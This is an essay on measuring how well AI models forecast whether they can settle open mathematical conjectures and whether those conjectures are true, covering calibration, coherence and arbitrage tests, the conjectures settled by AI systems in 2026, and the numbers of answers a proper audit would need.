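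Mathematicians' own probabilities may not be forecasts about truth. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, argues that they refer mainly to whether there is likely to be a reason for the statement to be true. He connects this to truth by a "no-miracle" principle, which holds that a surprising statement won't be true unless it is true for a reason. The principle applies only to fairly natural statements. The probability that a reason exists also differs from the probability that the question will be settled, because nobody may be able to find the reason.

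In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a model's forecasts of whether it could prove or disprove open conjectures. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Half were to be lesser-known and half somewhat known, and the model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one. It stated a probability for each conjecture, then worked on all of them until 1 September, using web search, computation and other copies of itself as reviewers.

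Eight of the conjectures already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts. Five more had no clear statement that matched the original problem, and for two of these, the model had correctly answered a flawed version of the question. One statement allowed a parameter to be zero, in which case its main equation imposed no condition. This left 87 conjectures, and the model settled nine of them.

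| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The forecasts implied about 54 successes, but there were nine. The expected calibration error was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than forecasting 50% for every conjecture. AUROC was 0.714, so a conjecture that the model settled usually had a higher forecast than one that it didn't. The 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75% included four of the successes.

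The ranking was less useful than this suggests. Subtracting the average error of 51 points from every forecast would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.087, close to the 0.093 from giving every conjecture 10%. Five of the nine successes came from two families of related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues kept related problems together in their analysis, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

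### Did the choice of problems cause the overconfidence?

The model chose the conjectures itself and kept only those with forecasts of 50% or more. This selection can't explain the gap on its own, because if a forecaster is calibrated at every level, discarding the forecasts below 50% leaves the others calibrated. But it does mean the study can't show whether a forecast of 5% or 20% would have been about right.

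The request may have inflated the forecasts. The model had to find 100 conjectures that met the threshold, and it gave exactly 50% to 21 of the 92 that were still open. It may have run out of problems that it rated itself likely to solve and rounded up other estimates to fill the list.

It is also unclear how much effort each conjecture received, because Khaitan and colleagues neither fixed a budget for each one nor reported the work done. If the model worked harder on the conjectures it rated most promising, that would have raised AUROC even if its initial ratings were unrelated to difficulty. The list of forecasts also assumed several weeks of work, although the paper describes the task as one or two sessions.

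The published forecasts allow a simple subgroup check on the 92 open conjectures. It counts the five flawed statements as unsettled.

| | Lesser-known | Better-known |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures | 46 | 46 |
| Average forecast | 65.0% | 57.9% |
| Settled | 8 (17.4%) | 1 (2.2%) |
| Gap | 48 points | 56 points |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.17 |

The model's forecasts were 7 points lower for the better-known conjectures than for the lesser-known ones, but its success rate was 15 points lower. A single correction fitted to all 92 conjectures would leave the forecasts about 4 points too low for the lesser-known ones and 4 points too high for the better-known ones. The AUROC of 0.17 depends on a single success, which happened to have one of the lowest forecasts in its group.

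None of this measures whether the model can predict which conjectures are true, because a proof and a counterexample both counted as success and the model never had to make a prediction.

### Tests that need no answers

Testers can already check beliefs for coherence, even beliefs about conjectures that nobody will ever settle. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tests the coherence of Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with public weights.

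The researchers used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For example, a hypothesis might follow from a premise, contradict it, or do neither. For each label, they separately asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?". The probabilities of answering yes to the two questions should sum to 1. For Qwen, they read the probability from the model's first word, yes or no, and also asked the model to state a probability.

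| | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of the sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 11.9% |

Judging by the first word of its answers, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Its stated probabilities were usually close to coherent but sometimes far off. Because the result can depend so much on how the model is asked, a tester has to choose how to ask before the test begins. Jev's answers also vary slightly when a question is repeated, but its average violation was about five times what this variation would produce.

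As with the earlier pairs that summed to 1.2, the average error must be at least half the gap. The minimum is about 15 points for Qwen's first word, 6 for its stated probabilities and 3 for Jev.

The texts were not mathematical, but the same questions work for conjectures. A tester can ask for the probability of P ≠ NP and, in a separate session, of P = NP. As with the three labels, a tester can also ask for the probabilities that a conjecture is provable from a list of axioms, refutable from it, or neither. If the axioms are consistent, exactly one of these is true, so the three probabilities should sum to 1. Jev's probabilities for three exclusive labels summed to 1.14 on average.

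A system's beliefs can also be checked for consistency when one conjecture implies another. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, so none has a real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved the weaker claim in October 2026. Before then, anyone could have checked whether a system gave the weaker claim at least as high a probability as the full hypothesis.

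Improving a model's calibration may not help it pass these tests. Li and colleagues cite evidence that methods for reducing calibration error can leave such violations in place.

### Betting against the forecaster

Coherence tests often express violations as money by treating each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if that answer is correct. At Qwen's first-word probabilities, shares in a statement and its negation together cost about 74 cents on average, so buying both in every pair would make an average profit of 26 cents. Buying both when they cost less than $1 and selling both when they cost more would make 29 cents. At Jev's probabilities, selling one share in each of the three labels would bring in $1.14 on average and pay out $1.

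A trader can also profit when prices are inconsistent with an implication. Suppose a system priced shares in the Riemann hypothesis at 80 cents and shares in the weaker claim about zeros, which the hypothesis implies, at 75 cents. A trader who sold a share in the hypothesis and bought one in the weaker claim would gain 5 cents immediately. If both claims were true or both were false, the shares would cancel out. If only the weaker claim were true, the trader would gain another dollar.

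Such tests need a list of related questions to trade on. Li and colleagues describe an audit called Jevify that used 4,749 families of such questions, including negations and different formats of the same question. The guaranteed loss was 0.081 for Jev and between 0.141 and 0.205 for open language models without special tuning. Other researchers have run the same kind of arbitrage on probabilities that language models output in words.

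These tests approximate the part of the logical induction criterion that forbids Dutch books. They cover only a short list of trades on a single day and leave out what traders gain when a theorem prover settles a claim.

A tester could approximate a little more of the criterion by asking the same questions every month. Suppose a developer's models keep raising their probabilities for one kind of conjecture, by an average of 5 points a month. If shares in those conjectures were priced at the models' probabilities, a trader who bought them each month and sold them the next would make a steady profit before any conjecture was settled. The tester could also give the model a checked proof of a conjecture and see whether its probability moves close to 100%.

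### Conjectures that now have answers

Testing the accuracy of beliefs about unproven claims requires some of those claims to be settled, and AI systems settled many in 2026. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which another team had already written in Lean. A model could settle a conjecture by proving either it or its negation. With at most $50 to spend on each conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, or 144 according to a stricter proof checker.

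These are unusual open problems. A Gemini model picked them from 2,649 candidates as interesting but not famous, and as good targets for automatic proof. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For 47%, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence listed no links or references, so few people may have tried to prove them.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 200 recent mathematics papers that contained a conjecture and took one conjecture from each. They gave these to three GPT models in turn, giving each later model only the conjectures that remained unresolved.

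| Model | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 | 49 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 11 | 15 | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 11 | 6 | 65% |
| All | 55 | 70 | 44% |

The only reviewers were new copies of the same models, which accepted 84% of these answers. Some counterexamples, such as a graph with a single point, were almost certainly cases the conjecture was not meant to cover. The reviewers often judged that a conjecture was missing a condition. An auditor who treated these conjectures as false would be testing whether a model can spot careless wording.

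Jenne and colleagues also had model scores for how likely each conjecture was to be solved soon. The scores averaged 0.34 for conjectures that were later proved and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, but the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. This fits the results from geometric analysis, where the forecasts gave a little information about the order.

The largest single batch of results came from OpenAI in October 2026. Leech and colleagues report that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, including full solutions to 63% of those. Counterexamples made up 21% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, so a test should use labels backed by a complete Lean proof, which 42% of the results had.

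In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found no support for the idea that AI systems mostly find counterexamples. Some of the best-known conjectures settled in 2026 could suggest this because they turned out to be false, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. Of the 100 most-discussed open problems, 32 were settled in six months. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

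Counterexamples account for about 20% of the results on prominent problems but 56% of those on randomly sampled ones. One likely reason is that people have searched for counterexamples to famous conjectures for decades, while no one has seriously tested some of the conjectures in new papers. A forecaster who learned from famous problems that conjectures are usually true would be far too confident about new ones. The shares may also understate how many conjectures were false, since a conjecture can be refuted without a counterexample in the usual sense, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis was by an algorithm.

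### "Open" doesn't always mean open

A model's training data may contain the answer to a problem that a list still describes as open. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were years old. ChatGPT also described five of its 100 conjectures in geometric analysis as open when they had already been solved.

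Filtering helps but doesn't remove the problem. Jenne and colleagues used a stronger model to recheck 2,261 conjectures that a smaller model had labelled open, and it rejected 337. Their solver still found several whose proofs had already appeared in later papers. A forecasting test therefore needs both the date of each proof and the date the model's training data ends.

### What did experts say beforehand?

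Human forecasts would give a useful comparison, but few experts have published numbers. The clearest case is a table in which Ryan Williams assigned a 70% probability to the Exponential Time Hypothesis and 25% to its strong version, both now refuted. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation appeared about a month after the original ones.

The squared errors are 0.70² = 0.49 and 0.25² ≈ 0.06, an average of about 0.28. Assigning 50% to both claims would have scored 0.25. But one refutation settled both, so they count as only one surprise. A calibrated forecaster should see a surprise this large in 30% of such cases.

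Williams's other probabilities show how much experts disagree. He gave 20% to P = NP, which a blogger at Computational Complexity (2018) considered nearly 20 points too high. He also gave 80% to NEXP = coNEXP, which would mean that every tautology with a short description has a short proof, in a suitable sense. The blogger found that hard to imagine. If someone proves P ≠ NP, the blogger's score on that question will be better than Williams's by only about 0.04, whereas if P = NP is proved, Williams's will be better by up to 0.36.

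In *Guessing the Truth*, the complexity theorist Richard Lipton recalled colleagues who thought they were good at guessing how open problems would turn out. He doubted it, citing the Hirsch conjecture in geometry, which a counterexample had recently disproved. Nobody can resolve that disagreement without a dated list of guesses. The wave of results in 2026 would have been an excellent test of expert judgement if many mathematicians had written down their probabilities in 2025.

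### A subgroup test on conjectures

A better test would record forecasts before anyone knows which conjectures will fall. It could work as follows:

1. Take a dated list of open conjectures written in Lean, and draw a random sample. Neither the model nor the tester should choose them for being easy.
2. Toss a coin for each conjecture to decide whether the model sees the conjecture or its negation first. Ask about the other version in a separate session.
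3. Before any attempt at a solution, ask for the probability that the statement is true and the probability of settling it within a stated budget.
4. Publish the groups and forecast levels that the test will use.
5. Give every conjecture the same budget, accept a proof of either version, and check it in Lean. Add any solutions that appear elsewhere before a final date.
6. Score the forecasts about settling on the whole sample, and the forecasts about truth on the conjectures with answers.

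The coin toss helps detect a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads. Suppose 80% of the conjectures are true and a model assigns 80% probability to every statement. It would look calibrated if it saw only the original conjectures. With half of them negated, only 50% of the statements it sees first are true, so its estimate is 30 points too high. A model may still recognise which version mathematicians proposed, so calibration should also be checked separately for original and negated statements. Each conjecture and its negation count as one observation, because the truth of one determines the truth of the other.

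Conjectures can sensibly be grouped by subject, age, how well known they are, and whether they come from a famous list or a single paper. The source is especially important, given the difference between 20% and 56% for counterexamples. Gowers's idea suggests another group, conjectures that mathematicians consider natural. Grouping by the type of reasoning the model writes down could also help, since this improved forecasts on exam questions.

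Existing lists could supply the sample. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) is a fixed edition from 6 October, ranked by language models and divided into 17 subjects. One branch of number theory and geometry has 117 problems, while five other subjects have only one or two each, so a tester would have to merge some subjects. Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* is much larger, but only 1,939 of its problems have Lean statements.

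The Lean statement must also match the conjecture, since a valid proof of the wrong statement gives a wrong label. Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the translation with the original. This check caught two faulty statements in an earlier draft. Some of their proofs assume facts from geometry that Lean's library doesn't yet contain. A tester could accept such proofs but should report them separately.

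### The easy ones get answers first

Even if every label is correct, the conjectures that get settled may differ from the rest. Suppose 600 of 1,000 conjectures are true, and the solver settles 10% of the true ones but 30% of the false ones because small counterexamples are easy to find. It produces 60 proofs and 120 refutations, so only a third of the settled conjectures are true. A forecaster who gave every conjecture a 60% chance of being true would look 27 points overconfident on the settled ones, even though 60% of the full set is true.

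The random sample of 200 shows signs of this. The first two models proved 41% of the conjectures they settled, and the third proved 65% of the 17 it settled after them. With so few answers from the third model, the difference could be partly chance. The 75 unresolved conjectures leave much more room for error. The share of the sample that is true could be anywhere from 27.5%, if all of them are false, to 65%, if all are true. This range also assumes that the models' answers are all correct.

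Reweighting can correct some of the bias. If conjectures of one kind have a 20% chance of getting an answer, each answered one can count as five. This works if true and false conjectures of the same kind are equally likely to get answers. Reweighting becomes unreliable when answers are rare. In geometric analysis, each of the eight lesser-known successes would count as about six conjectures, but the better-known one would count as 46, as many as the other eight combined.

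A tester can check the correction by spending more money on settling conjectures. In Adamczewski's experiments, each tenfold increase in spending settled roughly another 10% of the conjectures. The tester could estimate the share of true conjectures from those settled cheaply and see whether the estimate holds for those that cost more to settle. If it doesn't, the tester has little reason to trust it for the conjectures that remain open.

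### How many answers are there so far?

The table shows what the current collections would provide if someone divided them evenly into five groups and ten forecast levels, for 50 cells.

| Source | Conjectures with answers | Answers per cell | Probabilities of truth recorded beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaitan and colleagues | 9 of 87 | 0.2 | No |
| Adamczewski, Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 of 492 | 3 | No |
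| Jenne and colleagues, accepted by the reviewing model | 105 of 200 | 2 | No |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | about 234 of 4,000 | 5 | No |
| Ryan Williams, Exponential Time Hypothesis and strong version | 2 | – | Yes |

Measuring one cell to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 answers, before any correction for testing many cells. The 147 answers from integer sequences could measure a model's overall error to within about 8 points, but they are far too few to measure calibration within a subject. Pooling the collections wouldn't solve this, because each comes from a different population with its own share of true conjectures.

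A smaller, feasible test would check multiaccuracy on five separate groups without subdividing them by forecast level. It would need about 166 answers per group, or 830 in total, for the same margin after correcting for five tests. If models settle 30% of the conjectures, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, the test would require about 2,800 conjectures. At $50 each, attempting them would cost at most $140,000.

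The full audit described earlier, with 20 overlapping groups and ten forecast levels, needs at least 13,400 answers. At the same rate, getting them would take about 45,000 conjectures and cost up to $2.2 million. Left to Solve contains enough problems, but someone would first have to write more than 40,000 of them in Lean, and the models would have to do as well on them as they did on little-studied integer sequences. On the better-known problems in geometric analysis, where ChatGPT settled one in 46, getting that many answers would take over 600,000 conjectures.
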